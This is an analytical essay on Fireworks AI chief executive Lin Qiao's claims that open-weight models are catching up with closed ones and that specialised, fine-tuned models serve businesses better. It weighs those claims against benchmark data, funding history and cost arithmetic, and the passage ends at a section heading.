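# Lin Qiao on open-weight and closed AI models

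## Lin Qiao, Fireworks AI and its stake in open models

Lin Qiao is a computer scientist and the chief executive of Fireworks AI, a company in San Mateo, California, that runs and customises AI models for other businesses. Since 2024 she has argued in interviews, talks and essays that AI models anyone can download are catching up with those developers keep private, that many specialised models working together serve a business better than one general model, and that companies should own their AI rather than rent it. Fireworks, which she co-founded in 2022, sells services around downloadable models, so it stands to gain customers when businesses agree with her. This commercial interest does not make her claims false, but it is relevant to judging them.

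A language model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. In training, software feeds the model vast amounts of text and adjusts these numbers to improve its predictions of the next word. The long first stage, pre-training, can cost billions of dollars. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference, and providers usually bill for it by the token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long.

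An open-weight model, such as one in Meta's Llama series, is a model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Qiao usually says "open source" or "open model". The developer of a closed model, such as one in OpenAI's GPT series, keeps the parameters, and customers can use the model only through the developer's service or a licensed cloud. The difference matters a lot for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In one of Qiao's examples, an insurer wants summaries that follow its own template. The insurer can retrain an open-weight model as it likes and run the result where it likes, but with a closed model it can do only what the developer's service allows.

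### From databases to PyTorch

Qiao first worked on databases, including the BLU query engine at IBM's Almaden Research Lab, and at LinkedIn she helped develop Espresso, a distributed data platform, and Gobblin, a data ingestion framework, according to AI Engineer's speaker profile, *Lin Qiao*. She was then a senior director of engineering at Meta from July 2015 to September 2022, with more than 300 engineers under her, according to TWIML AI's *Lin Qiao*.

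Her best-known work there was on PyTorch, software for building neural networks. PulseAugur's *Fireworks AI CEO discusses AI infrastructure at PyCon US 2026* calls her a co-creator of PyTorch, which somewhat overstates her role. In a November 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Why Compound AI + Open Source will beat Closed AI*, she said that PyTorch began with a researcher who found the existing tools painful and made something different for himself. She took it on when Meta wanted one framework for both research and live products.

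Meta then had three frameworks: Caffe2 for mobile phones, ONNX for servers and PyTorch for researchers. Qiao said in Sequoia Capital's *Fireworks Founder Lin Qiao on How Fast Inference and Small Models Will Benefit Businesses* in August 2024 that her team first tried to join PyTorch's front end, the part a programmer sees, to Caffe2's back end, the part that does the computing. The two had not been designed to fit together, so the team gave up, kept the front end and rebuilt everything beneath it. Facebook's *Announcing PyTorch 1.0 for both research and production* instead described the result as a combination of all three frameworks. Qiao had expected the switch across Meta to take six months, but it took five years because loading data, training and inference all needed new software. She said the system was handling more than five trillion inferences a day by the time she left. Meta's *PyTorch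 builds the future of AI and machine learning at Facebook* (2021) supports the order of magnitude, citing "trillions" of daily operations.

This history gives her authority on how to run models cheaply for very large numbers of people. It is less directly relevant to how good other companies' open models will become, which depends on their research and budgets.

### A business without pre-training costs

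Qiao and her six co-founders, all from Meta or Google, first planned a general cloud service for PyTorch. ChatGPT appeared within months, and the customers they talked to wanted help with generative AI instead. Fireworks opened its public platform in August 2023.

Fireworks takes open-weight models that others have trained, runs them on processors it manages, and sells access. In November 2026, its home page, *Own your specialized intelligence*, listed Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 30 cents and $1.20. Customers can also fine-tune a model and have Fireworks serve the result. Qiao told Latent Space that the company keeps this cheap by using LoRA adapters, small add-ons that fine-tuning can produce instead of a complete new copy of the model. Between a hundred and a thousand adapters can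 share one base model in memory, so Fireworks can charge the base model's price for a customised one.

Fireworks also pools demand. A business launching an AI product cannot predict how much traffic it will get, so it buys too much hardware or too little. A provider with thousands of customers can even out fluctuations in demand.

Fireworks does not pay for pre-training, because it built the models it has released on existing open ones. A closed developer has to recover its training costs through the price of each token, which Qiao regards as a lasting handicap. Swyx, a Latent Space host, gave figures for OpenAI in 2024 that show the scale of these costs: $4 billion of revenue against $3 billion for training compute, $2 billion for inference, $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. The costs total $6.7 billion, but without training and research compute they would total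 $2.7 billion, leaving a profit instead of a loss.

Meta and the Chinese labs pay to develop the models that Fireworks serves, for reasons of their own, and Fireworks cannot make them continue. It also cannot stop a competitor from downloading the same files. When Swyx raised this with Qiao, she answered that product developers need speed and low cost, which take hard engineering on top of the model. She also said that prices can only go down where many firms deliver the same value. Together AI, Baseten and the cloud arms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete in this market. Fireworks therefore has a strong reason to sell customisation as well as plain hosting, and Qiao recommends customisation in her second and third claims.

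### The bet on inference

Qiao chose inference over training because she reasoned that training grows with the number of researchers, while inference grows with the number of people who use AI products, which is limited only by the world's population. Pat Grady, a partner at Sequoia, recalled on the firm's podcast in August 2024 that she had already put the idea to him about a year before.

This reasoning is less secure than it sounds as a forecast of where the money would go. The cost of a training run does not depend much on the number of researchers, and Qiao conceded that a single run could be very expensive. By Swyx's figures, OpenAI still spent 50% more on training compute than on inference in 2024. The reasoning works better as advice to a start-up, since a company of 40 people, the size of Fireworks that year, could enter the inference market without billions of dollars.

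Two later developments complicate this account. Models that reason at length before they answer use far more tokens per question, so inference can grow even when the number of users does not. Fireworks has also returned to training, which its home page now lists beside inference among its main products. This training is fine-tuning for customers, though, and its volume should rise with the number of companies that want their own models.

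### Scaling into bankruptcy

Her argument about cost starts with the computing time that a company must pay for each time someone uses its AI product. Most other software costs a lot to write but almost nothing to supply to one more user, so growth tends to make up for early losses. If each user of an AI product costs more than they pay, growth increases the losses, and a company can "scale into bankruptcy", as she put it in Lynn Chow's *SDS 971* (2026), a podcast transcript.

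Suppose an app charges $10 a month and spends $12 on inference for each subscriber. With 1,000 subscribers it loses $2,000 a month, which its founders could cover for quite a while. With a million subscribers it loses $2 million a month. If inference cost $6 per subscriber instead, the app would make $4 million a month before other expenses.

The arithmetic is sound for any company that cannot raise its price or limit use. Qiao says she sees this among customers, who typically test an idea on the strongest closed model, then look for something cheaper once the product sells. She says some keep people on waiting lists because they cannot afford to let them in. Companies with this problem are more likely to come to Fireworks, so her experience does not show how common it is.

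The argument supports cheap inference, not open models as such, and a closed developer can also supply cheap inference with a small model or a price cut. When Sonya Huang of Sequoia brought up OpenAI's falling prices in 2024, Qiao agreed that OpenAI was going smaller and cheaper, and based her case on customisation instead. The saving on pre-training gives open models a price advantage, but its size depends on how much money closed developers are willing to lose.

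### Three slogans and three funding rounds

Fireworks has described itself differently at each of its last three funding rounds. In July 2024 it raised $52 million in a round led by Sequoia. Its announcement, summarised by Plushcap, was titled *Fireworks AI Raises $52M Series B to Lead Industry Shift to Compound AI Systems*. A compound AI system combines several models with databases and other software. Sacra's *Fireworks AI* gives the valuation as $552 million. SiliconANGLE's *Fireworks AI raises $52M led by Sequoia at $522M valuation* (2024) gives a figure that looks like a one-digit error. Swyx remarked to Qiao that the company had no message before this round. She replied that the idea grew out of the needs of customers who found that one model could not solve their problems.

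By October 2025, the company was describing its direction as "autonomous intelligence", according to Lightspeed's *Our investment in Fireworks AI*. The phrase refers to models that retrain continuously and automatically on the use of the product they serve. Lightspeed, Index Ventures and Evantic led the company's $250 million funding round at a $4 billion valuation, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Fireworks AI raises $250M at $4B valuation to help enterprises with AI inference workloads* (2025). In March 2026, Qiao was still calling autonomous intelligence the company's mission.

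Fireworks then adopted the term "specialized intelligence" for models that a company shapes with its own data and work. *Fireworks Raises a $1.5 Billion Series D to Lead the Specialized Intelligence Revolution* (2026) announced on 16 July 2026 that Fireworks had raised $1.505 billion at a $17.5 billion valuation, in a round led by Atreides Management, Index and TCV. The new term no longer commits Fireworks to full automation. Apart from that, the product has changed less than the terminology, since Qiao was already selling open models tuned to a customer's workload in 2024.

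Fireworks' annualised revenue, a recent period's sales scaled up to a year, rose from $280 million in October 2025 to well over $1 billion in July 2026, according to Index Ventures' *Candid with Index* (2026). 20VC's podcast page *Lin Qiao* (2026) reports that the company expects $2 billion by the end of the year. Qiao has said that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, once brought in more than half of Fireworks' revenue and that the customer base has since broadened, as 东方财富网 reported in *英伟达投资企业Fireworks估值达1750亿美元* (2026).

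Sources disagree about how many tokens Fireworks AI processed each day in October 2025. TBPN Digest's *Fireworks AI raises 250m at 4b valuation to power application specific inference* (2025) gives 180 billion, while Fireworks announced more than 10 trillion at the time and in July 2026 put the October level at 15 trillion. Revenue offers a rough test. At 180 billion tokens a day, $280 million a year works out to over $4 per million tokens, more than Fireworks now charges for input to Kimi K3. At 15 trillion, it works out to about 5 cents, which is below the list prices on the company's home page, but Fireworks discounts repeated input by half or more and large customers can reserve capacity. The figures in the trillions are therefore much more likely to be right. By July 2026, the volume was above 40 trillion tokens a day.

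The sources also disagree about how much of Fireworks' traffic comes from specialised models, which matters more to Qiao's case. Fireworks announced in July that 95% of its tokens came from such models, while Index, an investor, wrote on the same day that the share was around two-thirds. The two companies might have defined "specialised" differently, but neither gave a definition. If the lower figure is right, about 14 trillion tokens a day came from unspecialised models, and plain hosting was still a large part of the business.

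In October 2026 Fireworks was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, according to 智东西's *黄仁勋投的复旦女学霸，又要融资了！估值冲刺2688亿* (2026), which cites Business Insider. The company declined to comment and had announced no completed round by early December. Shortly before the talks, an intruder used an internal credential to reach access keys in a small number of customer accounts. Fireworks has found no evidence that the intruder reached customers' models or datasets.

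### Where Qiao has made her case

Several of Qiao's longest public conversations have been with people who have a stake in Fireworks. Sequoia Capital has hosted her twice, the second time for the talk *When (and How) to Post-Train Your Own AI Models*. The investment firm 20VC invested in the July round days before its podcast with her appeared. Swyx said on air that he advises the company, but he still asked her some of the hardest questions on record. Her other appearances include a conference talk with the slides *AI Cloud for Agent Development* (Qiao, 2025) and Fireworks AI's own event, *Forge 2026*.

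| Date | Venue | Subject | Host's tie to Fireworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Sequoia Capital podcast | Inference and small models | Investor; led the 2024 round |
| November 2024 | Latent Space podcast | Compound AI and open models | One host advises the company |
| September 2025 | AI Conference, slides by Qiao | Building AI agents | None known |
| March 2026 | SuperDataScience podcast, transcript from Chow | Private data and autonomous intelligence | None known |
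| May 2026 | PyCon US keynote, summary from PulseAugur | AI infrastructure | None known |
| 16 July 2026 | Index Ventures interview | Career and specialised intelligence | Investor; co-led the 2026 round |
| 20 July 2026 | 20VC podcast | Token costs and the market for open models | Investor in the 2026 round |
| 3 November 2026 | Forge conference, page from Fireworks AI | Specialised intelligence | The company's own event |
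| Undated | Sequoia Capital event | Training after pre-training | Investor |

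## The claim that open models are catching up

Qiao first made this claim as a forecast in August 2024, when she told Sequoia Capital that open and closed models of the same size would converge in quality. She was referring to models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, or perhaps up to 100 billion. When Pat Grady asked whether closed models might always stay six months ahead, she again answered in terms of model size rather than time. She added, laughing, that they should come back to the podcast "after a couple of years" and see. She said Fireworks was building on open models on the assumption that the forecast would hold.

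By November 2024 she had dropped the size limit, telling Latent Space that the gap would shrink "to the point there's not much difference". In *Renting Intelligence is a Losing Game; Successful Enterprises Will Own It*, an op-ed of 22 January 2026, she wrote that open models "now match closed models in capability" (Qiao, 2026). Her examples, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2 Thinking, were all Chinese. Six weeks later she was more careful, saying in Chow's transcript that open performance "is converging" and that this will become more prominent in 2026. That is an odd prediction if open models already match closed ones, as she wrote in January.

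The claim that open and closed models converge at equal size could be true even if closed models kept a large lead permanently, as long as the leading closed models were bigger. That outcome would still suit a company selling small, customised models. The later versions of the claim rule out such a lead, so they need much stronger evidence.

### Why she expects convergence

In 2024 Qiao described a model as its architecture plus its training data, and said that developers all crawl much the same internet and use similar architectures. If nothing else affected quality, two models of equal size should be about equally good, whoever built them.

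Scores from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, suggest that a model's capability doesn't depend only on its size. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Meta's Llama 3 70B, from April 2024, scores 122.7 on the index, and its Llama 3.3 70B, from that December, scores 127.5. The models are the same size, and Epoch estimates that the later one took slightly less computing power to train, so better data or training methods probably made the difference. A developer that is ahead in these can keep its lead even when rivals' models are the same size, at least until its methods spread.

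Her second reason is that many more people work on open models. She thought these models had a richer community around them, not that they were inherently easier to customise. Epoch's scores give this some support. Stable Beluga 2, Stability AI's fine-tuned version of Llama 2 70B, scores about three points above Meta's own chat version. But this community mostly adapts base models that someone else has paid for, and the companies that fund them change. In 2024 Qiao named Meta as what she most admired in AI, for its commitment to open models. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, although an open version followed. In *Open Language Models*, an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, lists four key releases for 2026, all from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot.

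Qiao's third reason is that training data is running out. She told Latent Space that developers were approaching the limit of what was available, apart from synthetic data, which models generate. Larger training runs help less without more data, so progress would move to inference, where a model computes for longer on each question. This would weaken the advantage of companies that can afford the largest training runs and favour Fireworks, whose expertise is in inference.

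Two of her own remarks count against this. She said a very good large model can generate very good synthetic data, which helps whoever already has the best model. She had also warned in August 2024 against assuming that progress would level off. People at Meta once believed ranking and recommendation models had leveled off, but then new designs brought large gains. She thought generative AI was overdue for a similar surprise.

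### The o1 objection

A surprise of roughly this kind came the next month, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. That November, Alessio, one of the Latent Space hosts, told Qiao that Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B had closed the gap and o1 had then reopened it. Epoch's scores from May 2026 support his account, and the same thing has happened again since.

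| End of | Leading open model | Score | Leading closed model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 129.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1 |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 72B | 129.4 | o1-mini | 136.7 | 7 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.9 | o1 | 142.8 | 3 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 145.8 | Grok 4 | 147.4 | 2 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 146.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 8 |
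| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 8 |

The scores are uncertain by several points, so the gaps of one and two points are effectively ties. Qiao made her forecast just after the first of these ties. Whether open models have gained ground depends a lot on the starting date. They are closer now than in July 2023, when Llama 2 70B was 13 points behind GPT-4, but further behind than in July 2024.

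How long open models took to catch up with o1 depends on the test. On Epoch's index, Alibaba's Qwen3 passed o1 in July 2025, seven months after the full version of o1 came out. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, open models had still not caught up with o1 after 11 months.

Qiao replied to Alessio that open models already matched or beat closed ones in certain areas, and named coding and function calling, in which a model calls other software. She expected more such cases as developers specialised. This claim is about specialised models, so it does not answer the objection about general capability. Her example of coding was also doubtful at the time. In the same conversation, Swyx said he mostly used one of Anthropic's closed models in Cursor. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching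 Up?*, date the change to the summer of 2026. They write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's revenue.

She also said that f1, a model Fireworks had built on existing open models and was about to release, was approaching OpenAI's quality. Customers could use f1 only through Fireworks' service, so although it could show how far a company might get by starting from open models, it was not itself an open model that had caught up.

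### Can anyone check the equal-size forecast?

The "couple of years" ended in August 2026, but the forecast is still very hard to test because closed developers rarely publish the size of their models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts the original GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, but OpenAI has not confirmed that number. Google included the size in the name of one closed model, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, but Epoch has no index score for it. So there are hardly any pairs of open and closed models of equal size to compare.

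The leading open models have since grown beyond the range she gave. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. That is 28 times her upper limit. "Size" has also become ambiguous, because many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for any given token. Qwen3 235B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time, so its total is above her range while its active count is within it.

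The indirect evidence is fairly favorable to her forecast. Qwen2.5 72B, released in September 2024, scores the same on Epoch's index as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released the month before. Google's open Gemma 3, with only 27 billion parameters, passed both in March 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models of any size within a year. Small open models are clearly improving fast, but this evidence doesn't show whether a closed model of the same size would be better still, which is what her forecast was about.

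Comparing open and closed models at equal price would be a better test than comparing them at equal size, because prices are public and customers care about them more. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provides part of this comparison. In September 2026 it put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on one widely used index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open source, but the scores come from an independent tester. A proper test would also need the score of the best closed model available at the open model's price.

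### The three models she named

The January 2026 statement is easier to check. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek V3.2 scores 146.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking scores 145.6. The main closed models available that month were GPT-5.2 at 153.7, Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9. Poor hosting is unlikely to explain the gap, since Epoch ran DeepSeek V3.2 both on DeepSeek's own service and on Fireworks.

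The two open models matched some closed ones. GPT-5 mini scores 145.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 147.2, and both were only a few months old. Qiao's sentence is true of mid-range closed models but not of the best ones. A mid-range model may be good enough for summarising documents, but the op-ed did not make that distinction and could mislead a reader choosing a model for very hard work.

Her case would have been stronger six months later. In July 2026, Lambert ranked the open model Kimi K3 third in the world on his site Interconnects, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but ahead of the best models from Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, and beat Fable 5 on 12.

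### How far behind open models are

Most of the serious measurements rest on the same statistical idea. Models take different tests, and the tests get harder over time, so raw scores are not comparable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind Epoch's index, places the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on one scale. In the usual form of such a model,

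expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Software then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results.

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open models had been an average of three months, or about 7 points, behind the best models since January 2023. In May 2026 it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points for the year so far. For each day of the period, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is lenient because an open model can count as matching an earlier model with a somewhat lower score. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag was six months.

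The stricter figure fits the rest of Epoch's data better. An 8-point gap amounts to four months only if the best models gain 24 points a year. The top score rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 13 points a year. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take more than seven months.

Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. This is probably because open developers tune their models harder to the public tests. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. A company's own work is more like a private benchmark, so the larger figure may be the better guide for Qiao's customers. The lag also varies by subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind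 on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks in October 2026, and Epoch found one of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, has generally found a smaller gap between open and closed models. On 30 April 2026, its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave the two best open models 54 points on its Intelligence Index, against 60 for GPT-5.5 and 57 for the best models from Google and Anthropic. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the company's data to plot the lag over time. The lag peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. These results are some of the best evidence for Qiao's view.

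The most recent measurement, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), is less encouraging. He uses the company's Progress Index, which applies the same statistical idea and so allows comparison over several years. For each open model, he counts the days from when a closed model with at least the same score first went on public sale to when the open model's weights became public. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo in December. These figures go up and down without an obvious trend.

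They also show open models at their closest, just after a release. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, then drops suddenly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and by 3 December it was still the best open model but was 93 days behind. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every four to six months a new open model sets off talk that the gap has never been smaller. Florian Brand, talking with Lambert on Interconnects, added that each side then cites its favourite benchmark, and admitted that he does this too.

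Lambert sees evidence on both sides. According to 4o4-ai's summary of his predictions for 2026, he found it "surprising" that closed models' lead had not grown, given how much more computing power their developers have. He also thinks that closed models are more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. In the same predictions, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, he suggests that closed labs could come to dominate one technical area, perhaps by training models directly on users' feedback. Qiao urges her customers to train open models in much the same way.

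All these comparisons leave out models that closed developers have built but not released. Epoch lists one from May 2026, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, without an index score, and both Epoch and Raschka warn that closed labs may be further ahead than their released models show. A business choosing between models can ignore this, since it cannot buy an unreleased model. But every figure above probably makes open models look closer to the best AI that anyone can build than they are.

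### Lag and gap

Open models' lag in months can shrink while their gap in points grows. Suppose they are six months behind and the best closed models gain 10 points a year. The gap is then 5 points. If the closed models gain 20 points a year instead, the same six-month lag means a gap of 10 points. Even if the lag fell to four months at that faster pace, the gap would still have grown from 5 points to almost 7.

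These rates are realistic. On Epoch's index, the best score rose by about 11 points from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 a year later. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, about 20 points above GPT-5.2. The comparison is rough because Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds new results. In October 2025 it put o3 and GPT-5 about 7 points apart, but by May 2026 the difference was under 3.

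Raschka's figures avoid that problem because they all come from one day, 3 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, which put it 31 points and 93 days behind. Ergo had 323, which put it 45 points and 177 days behind. Ergo's lag in days was almost twice Kimi's, but its gap in points was less than one and a half times as large, probably because closed models improved faster in the autumn than in the summer. A three-month lag therefore meant a larger capability gap in December than it would have a few months before.

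Mozilla makes a similar conversion with data from METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind and that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. It also estimates that the task length for open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, which would prove Qiao right. But these rates depend on a small number of releases, and one model like o1 could change them.

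For many businesses, how long open models take to catch up matters more than how far behind they are in ability. On Mozilla's figures, both open and closed models can do tasks of under eight hours, so a company with only shorter tasks loses little by using an open one. A company that needs tasks of eight to twelve hours has to pay for a closed model or wait about four months. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, similarly objects to describing the gap with a single number, because it hides which abilities open models have and which they still lack.

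## The claim that many specialised models beat one general model

Even when a closed model is the best single model, a business might get more from several models working together, or from one it has retrained for its own task. Qiao has recommended both. In 2024 she talked mostly about combining models, and by 2026 mostly about retraining them.

Matei Zaharia and colleagues introduced the term "compound AI system" in a 2024 post for Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research. They meant a system that tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, turn this definition into mathematics by treating the system as a network. Each component i turns an input X into an output Y:

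Y_i = f_i(X_i; Θ_i)

Here f_i is an operation, such as running a language model or searching a database, and Θ_i stands for its settings, which can include a model's weights or the wording of its instructions. The links between components switch on or off depending on the request and earlier outputs, so two requests can take different paths through the same system.

Under this definition, a single model with a search engine attached is a compound system, but *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) states explicitly that a fine-tuned model on its own is not.

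### Why one model might not be enough

Qiao told Latent Space that Fireworks' customers kept running into the limits of a single model. A model makes things up, because it works by probability and always gives an answer. Its training data is finite and ends at some date, and it has no access to a company's private records. Models also have different strengths, so she recommends splitting a problem into narrow tasks and giving each one to a model that excels at it.

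Most of these are reasons to add tools rather than more models. A single closed model can also search the web and query a company's database, and it is less likely to make something up when given the right document. Only the point about different strengths favours using many models, and how much it matters depends on how much better the specialists are.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an insurance customer sends a photo of a flooded kitchen and asks how much the policy will pay. A compound system could handle the request like this:

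1. A router splits the request into parts: what the damage is, what the policy covers and what repairs cost.
2. A vision model turns the photo into a written description of the damage.
3. A function-calling model writes a query for the policy database, and ordinary software runs it.
4. Another call fetches repair prices, and a short program does the arithmetic.
5. A language model combines the results into a reply.

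Qiao told Sequoia Capital in August 2024 that she wanted a function-calling model to act as the router for hundreds of small expert models, all hosted by Fireworks. She compared this to the mixture-of-experts design, in which developers train the experts together as parts of one model. Her router would instead choose between separate models.

Splitting up a task also creates more places for it to go wrong. If each of the five steps works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole request succeeds only 77% of the time. A general model that got 80% of such requests right would do better. With specialists that worked 99% of the time, the system would succeed 95% of the time. So the specialists have to be very reliable, or the system needs a way to catch their mistakes.

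### Stating the goal instead of the steps

Somebody has to design those five steps. In an imperative system the developer writes them out, including what to do if one fails. In a declarative system the developer states the result they want and the software works out the steps. Qiao thinks both have value but prefers declarative systems, because most app developers don't know how to divide up a problem or which of the latest models suits each part.

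Qiao draws a comparison with SQL, the standard language for querying databases. An analyst can ask for every customer who spent more than $1,000 last year without saying which index to use or how many machines should do the work. A program called a query optimiser makes those choices. Qiao once worked in a research group that built query optimisers.

The comparison has a weakness. Every valid plan for a database query gives the same answer, so the optimiser only has to look for the most efficient one. Two ways of combining models can give different answers, so the software also needs a measure of quality. Lee and colleagues write the problem as finding the system Φ with the highest average score on N example requests:

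maximise (1/N) Σ μ(Φ(q_i), m_i)

where q_i is a request, m_i is information for judging the answer and μ is the scoring rule. If the scoring rule leaves out politeness, say, the chosen system could be accurate and rude.

Developers also can't train the whole system the way they train a single neural network. That method uses calculus to trace an error back through the network, which doesn't work through a database call. One substitute that Lee and colleagues describe, TextGrad, uses written criticism. A model assesses the final answer, other models turn its criticism into suggestions for each component, and another rewrites the components' instructions. Even with good toolkits, they find that fitting a compound system to a particular use takes a lot of human work.

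### From combining models to retraining them

Qiao argues for retraining because researchers preparing a model's training data have to guess what people will ask, and no product's real requests will match that guess exactly. Further training on the real requests can therefore improve quality, and it can also let a smaller, cheaper model do the job.

In June 2025 Fireworks launched a test version of reinforcement fine-tuning, in which software scores a model's attempts and reinforces the higher-scoring behaviour. Qiao compares it to farmers replanting seeds from the sweetest fruit. By March 2026 she was predicting "millions of models, one per application per use case", according to Chow's transcript. Under autonomous intelligence, software would repeatedly collect records of each model's use, retrain and test the model, and deploy the new version.

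An example she gave Sequoia suggests that full automation will be difficult. A customer was building a tool that completes text as people type. When the cursor is in a table cell, the tool could finish the cell, add more rows or do nothing. The customer can't tell from usage data which is right until a product manager decides what the tool is for.

She calls her goal complementary to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which she means one model that can do many kinds of task well. Her reason is that most of the world's data is private and AGI developers never see it. The two goals are compatible if the specialised models are built from a general one, but they conflict if the general model becomes so good that few companies bother to retrain it.

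Fireworks can run 100 to 1,000 adapters on one base model, so a million specialised models built as adapters would need between 1,000 and 10,000 running copies of the base model. The scarcer resource is probably people who can say what a good answer looks like in each of the million uses.

### Small, big, small

For products that must respond at once, such as fraud detection, Qiao recommends tuning models in the order "small, big, small":

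1. Tune a small model on the company's data. It trains quickly, so the team can see whether quality is rising and fix the data if it isn't.
2. Tune the largest suitable model on the cleaned data to get the best quality.
3. Use that large model to tune a small one, which is fast enough for the live product.

The team throws away the first small model, since its only purpose was to test the data. For agents that can work for hours, for example on legal research, the team can skip the last step and keep the large model.

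This sequence makes sense, but the small specialist can depend heavily on a large general model. Without a strong open model for the middle step, the final small model would probably be worse. The sequence also needs good tests at every stage. Qiao says many developers rely on "vibe testing", trying the product and seeing if they like the results, which is too subjective to guide training. Fireworks doesn't sell a testing product, but it released Eval Protocol, an open-source standard format that lets any testing system work with any tuning system.

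### Searching 100,000 set-ups

After choosing a model, a company has to decide how to run it. It can store the model's numbers at lower precision, which saves memory but can reduce quality. It can use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. It can also choose among different chips. Qiao says each of these building blocks has five to ten options and that together they give more than 100,000 combinations. Reaching 100,000 would take five blocks with ten options each, or eight with five each.

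Fireworks' optimiser, FireOptimizer, searches these combinations for a good balance of quality, speed and cost. Testing 100,000 set-ups for one minute each would take 69 days, so a practical search has to rule out most of them without a full test. The best balance also depends on the product. The developer of a voice assistant might accept slightly worse answers in half the time, while the developer of a medical tool might not. Qiao told Latent Space that a company should take the cheaper and faster option if the lower quality makes no difference to its product, and should run live tests on users to find out whether it does.

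### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first but later held back progress. As computing power became much cheaper, general methods that could use more of it, mainly search and learning, overtook the hand-built ones. In chess, for example, massive search beat programs designed around human strategy.

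Swyx told Qiao in November 2024 that specialist models give short-term gains, but then someone trains a general model that is ten times bigger on ten times more data, and its broader knowledge makes it better than all of them. He added that he was still undecided.

Qiao first replied that people once did everything for themselves and now do better by specialising. But people specialise because learning takes years and life is short, whereas a developer can train one model on law, medicine and programming at the same time, then run as many copies as it likes. The analogy works better for cost, since using a huge model to sort furniture listings is wasteful, as hiring a surgeon to do it would be.

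Qiao also replied that training data was running out. Swyx's objection did not depend on data, because he had said "whatever the current scaling law is". General models have kept improving since then, partly because developers used reinforcement learning to train them to reason for longer.

She could have given a better answer. Sutton's argument is a serious problem for hand-designed pipelines, but reinforcement fine-tuning is itself a general learning method that improves with more computing power. Developers can also build specialised models from each new general model. Qiao told Sequoia that tuning a function-calling model was much easier on Llama 3 than on Llama 2.

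How long a specialist stays ahead depends partly on how fast closed models improve. Suppose an open model trails the best closed one by 6 points on some task and tuning adds 10, so the specialist leads by 4. If closed models gain one point a month on that task, the lead lasts four months, unless the company tunes a newer open model. This is a good argument for continuous retraining, but the company has to keep paying for it.

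### Specialists against frontier models

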